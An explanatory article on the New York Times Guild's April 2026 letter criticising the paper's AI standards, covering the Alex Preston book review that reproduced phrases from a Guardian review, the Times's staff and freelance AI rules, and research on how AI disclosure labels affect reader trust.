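# The New York Times Guild's April 2026 letter on the paper's AI policies

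## The Times, its unions and its AI rules before April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the Times Guild, the union unit of about 1,500 editorial, advertising and support staff at The New York Times, told the paper's management in a letter that its standards on AI use were "woefully inadequate". The week before, news had broken that the paper had cut ties with a freelance critic who had used an AI tool on a book review that repeated parts of an earlier review in The Guardian. The union and management were negotiating a new contract at the time, and AI was one of several points that divided them, as Axios reported in *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026).

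The dispute is mostly about generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound in response to instructions. The Times had rules on it well before the letter, some public and some given only to staff. Management had written all of them and could change them. The union objected to this control as well as to the content of the rules.

### The union units and whom they represent

The NewsGuild of New York is a local union for journalists and other media workers. It is Local 31003 of The NewsGuild-CWA, the news industry branch of the Communications Workers of America (CWA). The CWA's news service covered the start of the Times talks in *With The Focus On Artificial Intelligence Protections* (2026). At the Times, the local represents three bargaining units (groups of employees who negotiate a contract together), according to a NewsGuild of NY press release (2026). Two of them are the Times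 Guild and the Times Tech Guild, which represents the paper's technology workers, including software engineers.

Each unit bargains for itself, so a clause that one wins does not apply to the other. The local's other workplaces also bargain separately. For example, the roughly 50 journalists at TIME magazine ratified a three-year contract with its own AI terms in May 2026 (NewsGuild of NY, 2026).

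US labor law gives employees, but not independent contractors, the right to bargain collectively. A freelance critic is normally an independent contractor who signs an individual agreement with the paper. The Times Guild's contract therefore did not cover the critic who wrote the book review, and no AI clause in it could have bound a freelancer directly. Such a clause could still have bound the Times, for example by requiring the paper to tell readers about AI use in anything it prints, including freelance work.

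### A policy and a contract

The Times's AI rules are a policy that management writes and can change on its own. A collective agreement is a contract that binds employer and union for a fixed number of years. The Times Guild's last agreement ran for three years and expired on 28 February 2026.

Human oversight means that a person must direct any AI use and check the output before publication. The Times's editorial principles already bar generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. *Fighting the Machine* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review account of AI bargaining, reports that managers have nonetheless been reluctant to accept the same rule as a contract term. If the rule exists only as a policy and the Times publishes an unchecked machine translation of an article, a reporter can complain to an editor, but the company decides whether it broke its own rule. It can also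 change the rule at any time. If the rule is in the collective agreement, the Guild can file a formal complaint, and someone from outside the company may end up deciding it. Management would also need the union's consent to drop the rule before the contract expires.

Isaac Aronow, an associate editor on the games team, co-chairs the union's AI subcommittee and sits on its bargaining committee. In The NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*, an interview from early March 2026, Aronow said that the paper was not yet putting AI-generated text on its website and that management was promising not to, but that "they could change their minds at any moment." Marc Lacey, one of the paper's managing editors, replied by email that the Times favored safeguards and had them, but that it was "imprudent" to add restrictions to a contract while the technology and its uses were changing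 so fast. Lacey told staff much the same on the day of the letter. TheWrap's *New York Times Guild Slams Paper's AI Policies as 'Woefully Inadequate'* quoted a message in which Lacey said the disagreement was over "whether we write AI restrictions and prohibitions into a contract lasting several years".

The two sides agreed, at least in public, that the Times should have AI rules, but they disputed who would have the power to enforce and amend them. A policy mainly lets management enforce rules against workers, by disciplining an employee or dropping a freelancer who breaks them. Management cannot always change a policy on its own, because a unionized employer generally has to bargain over changes to pay, hours and working conditions. An AI rule that affects discipline or performance reviews may well count as such a change.

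A grievance is a complaint that one side, usually the employer, has broken the union contract. The two sides first try to settle it themselves. If they can't, it can go to arbitration, where a neutral outsider hears both sides and issues a decision they have agreed in advance to accept. Unionized journalists at Politico and its sister site E&E News won an arbitration in 2025 over AI tools that management had introduced, as Axios noted.

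An unfair labor practice charge is an accusation, filed with the National Labor Relations Board, that an employer or a union has broken federal law on unions and bargaining, which the board enforces. Because the charge rests on that law rather than on a contract, a union can file one even when it has no contract in force, for instance if the employer refuses to hand over information that the union needs in order to bargain. The board's staff investigate a charge before deciding whether to pursue it. In May 2026 the local, NewsGuild of NY, announced two grievances and a charge on behalf of the Tech Guild. The grievances were over AI programs that, by its account, monitored members' performance, and the charge was over information that the Times had declined to provide.

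### The rules for staff

The newsroom had used machine learning for years before it had a generative AI policy. Aronow's examples in the March interview included a 2023 investigation that checked ships' reported positions against satellite images, and another that used pictures of craters to estimate the size of bombs dropped on Gaza. In such work, the software finds or measures something and a reporter writes the story. Generative AI can also write the story, and most of the Times's rules are about how much of that writing staff may let it do.

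From the start of 2024, a team under Zach Seward, the paper's editorial director of AI initiatives, built prototypes for using AI in the newsroom, according to *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge* (Jackson, 2025). By February 2025 the Times had also published general editorial guidelines on AI. Work that uses generative AI must be "vetted by our journalists" and "reviewed by editors", according to the excerpts in TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. Articles should also tell readers how the paper used AI and what it did to "mitigate risks, such as bias or inaccuracy".

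By March 2026, the paper's ethical journalism handbook included rules on AI. The Futurism reporter Dupré quoted two of them in *New York Times Accused of Running AI-Generated Article*. The first requires that "any use of AI must have human oversight" and follow the paper's usual standards and editing. The second says that if "we make substantial use of generative AI", then "we should disclose our process through clear labeling and explanations". The quoted passage doesn't define "substantial", so an editor who thinks a given use was minor has no obligation under this wording to disclose it.

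Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025) drew on internal messages, documents and videos to describe the guidance the Times sent to staff in February 2025. The company opened AI training to the newsroom and listed approved tools. One was Echo, a summarizer the Times had built and was still testing, which condensed the paper's own articles, briefings and interactive pieces. The list also included the Times's ChatExplorer, Google's NotebookLM, some Amazon products and, for programmers, GitHub Copilot. ChatGPT was not on the list, and staff could use OpenAI's models only through the Times's business account and with the legal department's approval.

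The Times was then suing OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its articles without permission. In Nieman Lab's *The New York Times will let reporters use AI tools* (2025), Joshua Benton pointed out the oddity that both defendants had products on the approved list, since Microsoft owns GitHub.

The company encouraged editorial staff to have these tools write search headlines, summaries and promotional copy, suggest edits, brainstorm interview questions, help with research and analyze the Times's own documents and images. It also told them what not to do. They were not to

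- draft an article with AI, or significantly revise one;
- enter other people's copyrighted material, particularly confidential information from sources;
- use AI to get around a paywall;
- publish machine-generated images or video, except to demonstrate the technology and with a label.

The company's reasoning was partly legal. It warned that careless use of some unapproved tools could waive the Times's right to protect its sources and notes.

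The ban on drafting is clear enough, but the ban on significant revision is harder to apply, because the same training documents gave staff a sample prompt for revising a paragraph to make it tighter. A reporter could evidently use that prompt once, but using it on every paragraph would probably produce a significantly revised article. The wording that Semafor reported doesn't specify when permitted tightening becomes a banned rewrite. The disclosure rule has the same gap. A few tightened paragraphs would hardly count as "substantial use", so readers would not be told about them.

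Benton thought the suggested uses were mostly sound. In Benton's view, the models of early 2025 made up too much to write news copy but were useful for work that a journalist could check afterwards. The one exception was another sample prompt in the Times's training material, which asked how often certain episodes of Hard Fork, a Times podcast, had mentioned AI. Benton would not have trusted the answer, because models at the time were bad at counting.

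Some employees told Semafor at the start that their teams might hold off on using the tools, for fear of laziness, dull headlines and inaccurate output. A year later, use had spread unevenly. In the March 2026 interview with The NewsGuild, Aronow described a search tool that reporters were using on the Epstein files, an in-house program called Cheatsheet for going through large amounts of data, and wide use of Google's Gemini. Management was also pushing an AI assistant called Glean. Aronow said that plenty of prize-winning colleagues had never used any of these tools and that many were uncomfortable with them.

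### What bound a freelancer in January 2026

The book review ran on 6 January 2026. The public record does not establish which AI rule, if any, applied to its author on that date, though the answer matters for judging the Guild's complaint.

In December 2017 the Times reminded its freelancers by email that their contracts required them to comply with the applicable parts of its ethical journalism policy. Splinter published the email in *The New York Times Demands Its Freelancers Follow Its Bad Social Media*. A May 2026 memo, reproduced in full in Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, contains nearly the same sentence, so this general duty probably applied in the years between. Copying another critic's phrases without credit breaches basic standards of journalism with or without a machine, so the paper hardly needed an AI rule to act on that part of the case.

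It is less clear whether freelancers also had a rule about AI itself. The May 2026 memo refers to a "formalized" policy that bans nearly all use of generative AI by freelancers. The Times called the memo a "periodic reminder", so the policy was presumably older, but the memo does not say when it was adopted. The Times did not give a date either when Futurism asked about the memo. Dupré reported in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers* that the paper replied that it regularly sends freelancers updated guidance and that in-house journalists have separate guidelines and approved tools. The freelance ban may have been in force in January 2026, or the paper may have adopted it after the book review came to light.

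The other possibility is the handbook. When Futurism asked in March 2026 about an essay by an outside contributor, the Times pointed to its AI policy and the handbook, so it seems to have regarded both as covering freelance work. If the handbook's AI passages were already in place in January, freelancers had to ensure human oversight of any AI use and disclose substantial use. Those requirements are much looser than a ban, and a critic could have concluded from them that an AI edit was acceptable as long as a person checked it.

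The Times took a stricter position once the case was public. A spokesperson told TheWrap that "reliance on A.I." and the inclusion of another writer's unattributed work were a serious violation of the paper's integrity and fundamental standards, for both staff and freelancers. The statement cites no specific AI rule or date. It is also hard to reconcile with the February 2025 staff guidance, which encouraged Times journalists to ask AI for edits, unless "reliance" means something well beyond ordinary use.

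## The book review that repeated a Guardian review

The book was *Watching Over Her*, a novel by the French writer Jean-Baptiste Andrea in which a dying sculptor looks back on his life in twentieth-century Italy. It had won the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award, before Frank Wynne translated it into English. The British edition came out on 28 August 2025, according to The Portobello Bookshop's listing, and Christobel Kent reviewed the novel in The Guardian that month. The US edition followed on 6 January 2026, according to the page of its publisher, Simon & Schuster, and the Times ran a review by Alex Preston the same day.

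Preston is an English novelist and critic who has written six books. He had reviewed for the Times since 2021 and had also written for the Observer, the Financial Times and The Guardian. He also works in finance, as head of advisory at the investment firm Man Group.

Late in March, almost three months after the review ran, a reader told the Times that it resembled Kent's. The paper investigated and spoke to Preston, who admitted that he had used an AI tool and had missed the Guardian material in its output. On Monday 30 March, the Times emailed The Guardian about the similarities and added an editors' note to the review, with a link to Kent's. A spokesperson said that Preston would no longer write for the paper. The next day, Preston told The Guardian that he was "hugely embarrassed" and apologized to the newspaper and to Kent, according to Graphic Online's *New York Times drops freelance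 journalist who used AI*, a reprint of The Guardian's news story.

The Times left the review online under the note. The AI and copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduced the full text in *New York Times reportedly published book review of "Watching Over Her"* (2026). The Times says in the note that the tool "incorporated material from the Guardian review into his draft" and that Preston failed to find and remove it. It calls his reliance on AI and his use of another writer's unattributed work a clear violation of its standards.

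The note also says that Preston told the Times he had not used AI in his previous reviews for the paper, and that the editors had "found no issues in those pieces". TheWrap counted six reviews by him between 2021 and 2026, so there were presumably five others to check. The note doesn't describe how the editors checked them. Comparing each piece with other reviews of the same book could reveal copying, but it could not show whether a model had written sentences that match nothing in print. The Times had mainly Preston's word that he hadn't used AI in that way, though anything he filed in 2021 predates ChatGPT.

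### The matching passages

The Guardian's news story set phrases from the two reviews side by side.

| Kent in The Guardian | Preston in the Times | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" | "lazy, Machiavellian Stefano" | added comma |
| "a song of love to a country of contradictions" | "a love song to a country of contradictions" | "song of love" becomes "love song" |
| "battered, war-torn, divided, misguided and miraculous" | "battered, divided, misguided and miraculous" | "war-torn" dropped |
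| "an Italy where life is costume and the performance of art" | "an Italy where life is performance" | shortened |
| "circuses spring up on wasteland" | "circuses rise on wasteland" | different verb |

Stefano is a character in the novel. The other four phrases all come from one sentence of Kent's, which the Times version cuts from 35 words to 27 and splits in two, keeping the images in the same order. Two critics would be unlikely to use the same four adjectives and then mention circuses on wasteland, even though both might call a novel a love song to Italy.

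The match therefore establishes that Kent's text was the source, but not who or what reworded it. A language model told to smooth a passage will drop an adjective and swap a verb, and so will a person disguising a borrowed passage.

The copying seems to have been concentrated in one place. ChatGPT Is Eating the World found that many words in the second-to-last paragraph of the Times review were identical to words in the last paragraph of Kent's. Elsewhere the blogger, who described the check as a quick review, found at most "a couple words here or there". The literary scholar Kavanagh (2026) wrote in *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* that Preston's piece drew "full paragraphs" from The Guardian, which is more than these comparisons support.

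Even one paragraph can matter a good deal in a book review, depending on which one it is. The blogger observed that both reviews were largely plot summary, and two summaries of the same plot will overlap anyway. But Kent's sentence was the concluding judgment on the novel, and Times readers got it under Preston's name.

### What Preston asked the tool to do

Preston told TheWrap that he had used an "A.I. editing tool improperly on a draft I had written". The Times spokesperson said he had used a tool "to assist him in producing the piece". Preston's account suggests a minor editing mistake, while the spokesperson's wording could also mean that the tool wrote the review.

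The two accounts are closer than they first appear. The editors' note refers to "his draft", so the Times evidently accepted that Preston had written one, and Preston later described asking the tool for much more than corrections. The fullest account comes from Sam Leith, literary editor of The Spectator, who had commissioned Preston in the past and asked him what had happened. Leith printed the reply, with Preston's permission, in *Why LLMs Ruin Everything*. Preston wrote that the draft was under length and that he was "rushing badly and drowning slightly". He asked the tool to "expand and smooth" it, and gave it instructions on US spelling and Times house style, such as the use of "Mr.", which he says he always gets wrong.

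So the draft wasn't finished, and by Preston's account the tool supplied some of the missing length, though how much is unknown. Preston maintains that the review was his "in the vast majority of its substance", but nobody can check that without the original draft. A comment piece in the British magazine UnHerd says, without giving a source, that the commission was for 1,000 words, and calls it odd that a journalist would fall short of a word limit.

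It is unclear whether Preston saw the added sentences before he filed. He told Leith that he had looked at how the tool "tidied up the end of the review" but didn't realize that it had added Kent's language. A columnist in UnHerd did not believe that he could have missed the additions. The columnist thought Preston had probably read the whole text and knew that some sentences weren't his, but didn't know that they were Kent's.

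The position of the copied passage supports the columnist's reading, because it is in the second-to-last paragraph and the end of the review is the part Preston says he checked. His statement is also compatible with that reading, since he says only that he failed to recognize the language as another critic's. If he had never read Kent's review, he couldn't have recognized the language, but he would still have known that he hadn't written it.

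Preston also called himself someone "naively and clumsily using a tool they didn't understand". The Guardian reported that earlier in 2026 he had written an article for Man Group's website titled *The AI Bubble*. That makes his claim of naivety a little less convincing, although a person can write about AI as an investment without knowing where a chatbot's text comes from.

### How an edit can bring in someone else's text

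A model can correct spelling and house style using only the draft, and it needs little more to smooth sentences that are already there. But if a review is 200 words short, the model has to add 200 words about a novel it hasn't read. A reader commenting on Leith's essay argued that asking a tool to extend a review of a new book is asking for plagiarism, because the tool has only other critics' opinions to go on.

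A language model bases its answer on what it learned in training and on the text it is given at the time, which includes the user's request, any attached files and any pages the software fetches. Kent's sentence could have reached the model in several ways.

The tool may have found Kent's words through a web search. Many chatbots can search without being told to, and the software then gives the model text from some of the results to use in its answer. A request to expand a review of a named novel might well trigger such a search. The tool could have found the main passage without reaching The Guardian, because Simon & Schuster reprints Kent's "country of contradictions" sentence as praise on its page for the book. It's unclear whether the publisher had posted the blurb by the time Preston was writing. The Stefano phrase does not appear on that page, so the tool, or Preston, probably had the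 review itself or a longer extract.

If Preston had pasted Kent's review into the request, or uploaded notes containing passages from it along with the draft, the model could have worked in Kent's sentences. This can happen innocently, when a writer forgets that their notes contain someone else's words.

Models sometimes reproduce **memorized text** from their training data nearly word for word, mostly text that appears there many times. Kent's review was only months old when Preston filed, and a model's training data usually stops some months before its release. This looks the least likely of the three routes, but nobody can rule it out without knowing which model he used. One of the UnHerd pieces names ChatGPT, again without a source. Preston and the Times mention only an AI tool in their public statements.

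The technology site The Decoder reported in *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* that the tool "went online and grabbed passages" from Kent's review. The near-identical wording shows that the model, if a model did it, had Kent's text. By contrast, the same article describes a recent case at the technology site Ars Technica in which ChatGPT apparently could not open a blog and made up quotations from it. But the wording is just as likely if Preston pasted the review in as if the tool found it online. The search explanation fits better with Preston's claim that he didn't know the lines were there, so it is only as strong as that claim. His chat history would probably settle the question, but neither he nor the Times included it in their public accounts.

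Leith briefly considered a fourth possibility, that Preston had copied Kent's review himself and blamed AI because that was less embarrassing. He rejected it, arguing that no sane person would plagiarize The Guardian in The New York Times and expect nobody to notice. That is a fair argument about motive, but the text of the two reviews can't rule the possibility out. Leith disclosed that he was a friendly acquaintance of Preston's.

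Leith also guessed that Kent's lines survived nearly intact because the model had little to blend them with, since critics usually file a few weeks before a book comes out, when hardly any other reviews exist. But the British edition had been out for four months, and the Portobello listing quotes praise from Elle and the Daily Mail as well as The Guardian, so some other material, though not much, was available in English.

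### Copying and undisclosed AI use

The Times has not clearly separated Preston's reliance on AI in his review from his use of unattributed work. The editors' note calls the two together "a clear violation", and the spokesperson's statement also combines them. Neither makes clear whether one alone would have been enough to end his work for the paper.

The copying was itself a breach, even if Preston didn't know about it, because writers are responsible for what they file. The editors' note says he failed to spot the material, which comes close to accepting his account, but it still treats the result as a violation.

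Whether Preston's AI use was a breach depends on which rule applied. Under a ban, any request to expand a draft would have been a breach. Under the handbook's looser terms, it depends on whether the use was "substantial" and whether a person checked the output. Asking for American spellings would hardly count as substantial, but having the tool add sentences to an opinion essay, including part of its final verdict, probably would. A look at the end of the text is also weak oversight.

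Other newsrooms have taken down articles over AI use alone. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases in the trade publication Press Gazette, records that the Australian news site Crikey removed a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against its strict policy. Editors at the Sydney Morning Herald removed a piece by an academic who acknowledged that AI had helped her write it. The Times kept Preston's review up.

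Most commentators on the case thought the AI use was more serious than the overlap with the Guardian review, or at least more neglected. Kavanagh, who also reviews for The Guardian, noticed that Preston's apology dwelt on the "overlapping language" he had failed to remove, as if removing it would have put things right. Kavanagh argued that readers of criticism rely on an unspoken pact that the response to the book is the critic's own, and that Preston broke it by not disclosing what he had done. The UnHerd columnist went further, arguing that taking "the words of no one in particular" is as bad as plagiarism. Leith was gentler with Preston and believed his account, but still thought the Times was quite right to drop him.

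The columnist overlooks a difference between the two wrongs. Copying takes credit from a particular person, and Kent was owed an apology and a link. Publishing machine text with no single source deceives readers about whose judgment they are reading, but there is no one in Kent's position to complain.

The case came at a nervous time for publishing, less than two weeks after Hachette canceled Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* over its use of AI, as Schaub noted in Kirkus Reviews. Even so, the Times learned of Preston's AI use only because a reader recognized another critic's phrases. Had the tool padded the draft with bland sentences of its own, its use would have been much harder to catch, and the Times would probably have had no reason to ask him about it.

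## What the letter said and how its claims hold up

The Guild sent its letter eight days after the Times put the editors' note on Preston's review. Isaac Aronow, Parker Richards and Lydia DePillis signed it as leaders of the union's AI subcommittee. They addressed it to publisher A.G. Sulzberger, chief executive Meredith Kopit Levien, executive editor Joe Kahn, opinion editor Katie Kingsbury, and managing editors Marc Lacey and Carolyn Ryan. Lacey and Ryan also represented management in the contract talks, so the letter was partly a bargaining document.

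It begins with "serious concerns about the use of A.I. — and the resulting plagiarism", as Axios quoted it, and soon turns from one review to the whole paper. Human journalists make the Times reliable, the signers wrote, and readers lose trust when it publishes AI-generated work, "intentionally or not". TheWrap reported five complaints about the rules and how the company follows them:

- The public guidelines are "often unclear or open to interpretation".
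- The company tells staff to use AI "ethically" but gives them little guidance on what that means.
- It tells them to use AI "transparently" but often fails to disclose how it used AI in stories.
- It has at times said that AI did work that Guild members had done.
- The guidelines put the burden on writers and editors instead of company leaders.

The review was the only story the letter named. The letter also proposed no new wording, and Aronow set out the union's demands separately, in an interview with Axios. Some of the complaints are therefore easier to check than others. Anyone can read a rule and decide whether it is vague, but the claim that the company "often" hides its AI use covers an unknown number of articles, and the letter gives outsiders no leads for finding them.

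Lacey answered the same day in a letter to staff. Lacey agreed that strong AI guidelines would protect the integrity of the paper's work and keep readers' trust, but objected to writing them into the contract, arguing that AI's "rapid change is precisely why we must remain flexible." Lacey also reported a tentative agreement on disability accommodations, which management had earlier tried to tie to its AI proposal.

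In the passages that TheWrap published, Lacey defended management's freedom to change the rules but not the rules as written. A policy can be badly written even if the company is right to keep it out of a contract. Flexibility also weakens management's position, because a policy that it can revise at any time should be easy to clarify. Management could probably have defined "substantial use" the next day without opening a negotiation.

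### The complaints against the wording of the rules

The complaint that the rules are vague is fair for the public rules but less so for the internal ones. The handbook does not define "substantial use". The February 2025 staff guidance was more specific, except in its ban on using AI to "significantly" revise an article.

Other newsrooms are no more precise. Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, cite a 2023 study by Becker, Simon and Crum of 52 news organizations that had published AI guidelines. Of these, 90% required some disclosure, but 82% did not specify how or in what circumstances. Most American papers appear to have no public rules. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, looked for AI policies at 200 newspapers and found none at 186 of them. Later in April, the Times spokesperson Danielle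 Rhoades Ha told CJR that the paper had "industry-leading protections". That may well have been true, but the industry's standard was low. In the same statement, she promised that staff would use AI tools "ethically and with transparency", the two terms the letter had just complained about.

Russell and colleagues also suggest a clearer policy, in which a newsroom would publish which uses of AI need no disclosure, such as grammar checks; which are allowed if the paper discloses them, such as summaries and deeper rewrites; and which are forbidden, such as generating a whole article. The Times's internal guidance already listed permitted and forbidden uses, but the version Semafor reported had no list of uses allowed on the condition that readers are told. With such a list, a reporter who had run every paragraph through the "make it tighter" prompt could check whether the article needed a label.

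The letter's argument is weaker on the word "ethically". Staff had training videos, sample prompts and a list of prohibitions, which is more than "little guidance". The Times's public principles, as TheWrap quoted them, also come close to defining the word, requiring the first principles of journalism to apply "just as forcefully when machines are involved". On that reading, AI use is ethical if the result would have been acceptable without AI.

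That works well for old wrongs committed with a new tool, such as copying a rival or exposing a source. It doesn't help much with questions that arose only once machines could write. Suppose a critic who has read the novel asks a model for a closing paragraph and agrees with every sentence of it, and the paragraph is accurate and copies nobody. Journalism's older rules barely cover this, because the people who wrote them could assume that whoever signed a review had composed it. The Guild's complaint is correct about such cases, which are the ones where a conscientious employee would most want an answer.

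### Undisclosed use and misplaced credit

The best outside evidence on undisclosed AI use at the Times is the audit by Russell and colleagues, who ran articles through Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. For June to September 2025, Pangram flagged 2.94% of the Times's opinion pieces and 1.80% of its other articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share for non-opinion articles was higher than at The Washington Post (0.55%) or The Wall Street Journal (0.74%).

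False alarms probably account for only a small part of this. Of 5,029 opinion pieces that the three papers ran before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, the detector flagged five. But about 86% of the flagged articles at the three papers mixed human and AI text, and the detector can't show what the AI was used for. Some may contain AI text only because a person quoted in them had used a model to write a statement. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who created Pangram, also helped write the audit.

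The Guild also claimed that the Times didn't tell readers about its use of AI text. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed any AI use, but each article came from a different newspaper, so at most one was from the Times. They also describe AI use in the opinion pages of the three national papers as almost completely undisclosed. That finding is more relevant, but the Guild was accusing the company, and much of the opinion writing came from guest contributors, who may not have told their editors either.

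The audit makes it plausible that the Times published unlabeled AI text in 2025, but it does not establish how often the company knew. The handbook requires labels only for "substantial use", so the Times could also have published a good deal of unlabeled AI-assisted work without breaking its own rule. If so, the unlabeled work the letter described resulted from the rule's wording, and stricter compliance would not have prevented it.

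The union could have helped its case by naming an example. NewsGuild of NY says the Times refused the Guild's repeated requests for information about AI, which would explain why the letter contains no figures. But Guild members write and edit the paper, and some presumably knew of particular articles. They may have kept quiet to avoid exposing colleagues.

The charge that the Times credited AI with human work is even harder to assess, because without an example, nobody outside the paper can tell whether the signers meant one careless caption or a regular practice. This could happen if reporters spent weeks labeling satellite images by hand so that a program could find more of them, and a note under the article then said that AI had found them all. Such a note would be inaccurate, and therefore wrong even without a rule about AI. The handbook's disclosure wording covers AI use that readers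 aren't told about, and it offers no obvious remedy for the opposite error.

The public principles clearly support the complaint about the burden on writers and editors, since they require journalists to vet AI-assisted work and editors to review it. Management could answer that journalists and editors have always been responsible for accuracy, and that a chief executive can't check a quotation. The company had also taken on some duties itself by choosing which tools to approve and sending some uses to the legal department. Still, a company that encourages its staff to use a tool known to make things up creates some of the checking they must do. The principles, as TheWrap quoted them, don't mention extra time or staff for it.

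### Vague rules or weak enforcement

The obvious objection to the letter is that it draws a lesson about the rules from someone who broke them. Preston's printing Kent's sentence as his own would have been a violation under any wording, and the Times said so for staff and freelancers alike. Preston said he had used the tool improperly and failed to catch the overlapping language, not that he had misread a policy. A longer definition of "ethically" would not have helped him catch it. On this view, the Times failed to check the piece properly, since Kent's review had been online for more than four months and nobody at the paper compared the two before publication. The remedy would be better checks on freelance copy, and there would be no reason to add clauses to a contract for staff who had done nothing wrong.

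The objection is right about the copying. The Guild's best reply is about the AI use. Editors can enforce a rule only if they learn what a writer has done, and usually only the writer knows how much the tool did. If only "substantial" use needs disclosing, editors will tend to hear only from writers who think their use was substantial.

A rule could instead require every contributor to state, when filing, whether they used AI and for what. Russell and colleagues recommend this for opinion pieces by outside writers. Preston would then have had to lie to conceal his AI use, which he might have done, whereas in January he seems only to have had to say nothing. He admitted using AI when the Times asked him, although the editors already had Kent's review.

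The Times's later conduct gives the reply some support. In May it reminded freelancers of a policy that bans using generative AI to draft, edit or rephrase their work. It told Dupré that "we wanted to be clear about our policies". The ban is far more exact than the handbook, so the paper could write a precise rule when it wanted one. But it remains unclear whether the ban already applied in January. If it did, Preston broke an explicit rule, and the case was a poor example for the letter to use.

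The letter complained about a freelancer, although the staff union's contract could not cover him. In the memo that the Times sent to freelancers in May, which Pugliese reproduced, the paper's standards editor, Susan Wessling, said that readers "do not distinguish between freelancers and staff journalists". If that is true, a critic's lapse also hurts the staff's reputation, which gives the union a reason to complain.

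### Whether readers lose trust

The signers wrote that readers lose trust when the Times publishes AI-generated work, intentionally or not. Taken literally, this is wrong, because AI text that nobody notices may mislead readers but won't lower their opinion of the paper until they find out. Researchers can test a narrower claim, that people trust a news outlet less once they know it used AI.

In Pew Research polling cited by Russell and colleagues, 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident in a news article if they knew that AI had written it. But people's predictions of their own reactions are weak evidence, and experiments have mostly found modest effects.

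Toff and Simon ran one of the earlier studies, with 1,483 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read one of three AI-generated articles, on the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the investigation of Hunter Biden. Some saw a label saying that AI had generated the article, and some saw a list of the news reports the article drew on. On average, participants rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10 if they saw the label and 5.9 if they didn't. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a sixth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings varied.

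The label made no measurable difference to how accurate or fair people thought the article was. They apparently found nothing wrong with the text but still rated the outlet lower. Models write much better now, but the study's age is less of a problem than it would be if bad writing had lowered the ratings. A better reason for caution is that public attitudes to AI may have changed since the study.

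Trusting News, an organization that helps newsrooms earn their audiences' trust, worked with Toff on a larger project. *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes the project's reader survey and two experiments. For the survey, ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put AI labels on real stories and invited readers to respond. Of those who did, 42% said the label made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. Readers with strong feelings about AI were probably the most likely to respond, so the 42% may well be too high for readers in general.

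The experiments used paid participants and compared people who saw a label with people who read the same story without one. In the first, with 3,995 people, labels saying that AI had transcribed interviews or analyzed documents caused a small but statistically significant drop in trust in the outlet. A label saying that AI had written the first draft was also associated with lower trust, but the difference could have been chance. In the second, with 2,008 people, a label on AI-assisted summaries had a similarly uncertain effect, and a label on translations had almost none.

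This pattern is awkward for the letter's argument, because readers seem to react to the mention of AI almost regardless of the task. If they objected above all to machine writing, the label about drafting should have done the most harm, and the one about transcription, which many reporters regard as a chore, should have done little. An earlier study of headlines by Altay and Gilardi, which Prajod and colleagues discuss in the work described below, suggests one reason. People took "AI-generated" to mean that a machine did everything without human supervision. Preston's review was, by his own account, AI-assisted, so readers who saw the letter's phrase "AI-generated work" could easily have pictured something worse.

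### Labels that do less harm

This is a problem for the Guild, which wanted clearer disclosure, because in these experiments disclosure lowered trust. The size of the drop seems to depend on the label.

In Toff and Simon's study, the AI label lowered trust mainly among people who didn't see the list of sources. Such a list gives readers some way to check an article, however it was written. It would have been an odd remedy for Preston's review, since an honest list would have had to include Kent.

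Trusting News varied the amount of detail in the labels in its larger experiment. The shortest labels said only that AI was used. Longer ones added, in turn, how it was used, that a person had reviewed the work, and why the newsroom had used it. Confidence in the outlet rose with each added detail but stayed below the level among people who saw no label or one saying that no AI was used.

A smaller experiment pointed the other way. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people around a research campus and excluded six who had not noticed or read a label, leaving 34. Participants read twelve short articles that ChatGPT had adapted from real news stories, four in each of three sessions. The first session had no labels. In the other two, one group saw one-line labels and the other saw a paragraph with a description of what the AI had done, a statement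 that people had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors. Participants could spend tokens to see an article's source, and after each session they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| Measure | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
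| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line labels did not clearly reduce trust. The detailed ones lowered trust in the lifestyle articles and were associated with fewer subscriptions, especially when the text was labelled as mostly written by AI. Willingness to subscribe then fell to 22%, though judging by the percentages, that was four people in a group of 18. The session without labels always came first, so tiredness or boredom may also explain some of the change. Afterwards, 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed labels, so their preferences did not match the labels' effect on trust.

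On the question of detail, the Trusting News experiment deserves more weight because it had about a hundred times as many participants and compared the different labels directly with no label. Prajod and colleagues do show that a longer label isn't automatically safer. Readers of their detailed label learned that AI was responsible for "initial story development, writing, and factual synthesis", and a sentence about human review seems unlikely to make up for that. A disclosure's content probably matters more than its length.

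Some newsrooms hide the explanation behind an icon until the reader moves a cursor over it. Trusting News tested this too, and suggests that a label readers must click to open might be "a happy medium". But only 44% of people noticed the hover labels (26% for translations), while more than 80% noticed labels in the sidebar or at the foot of the article. A label that three out of four readers miss can't do much harm to trust, but the Guild would have good reason to reject it as a way of meeting its demand, because it does little to inform readers.

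### What this means for Times subscribers

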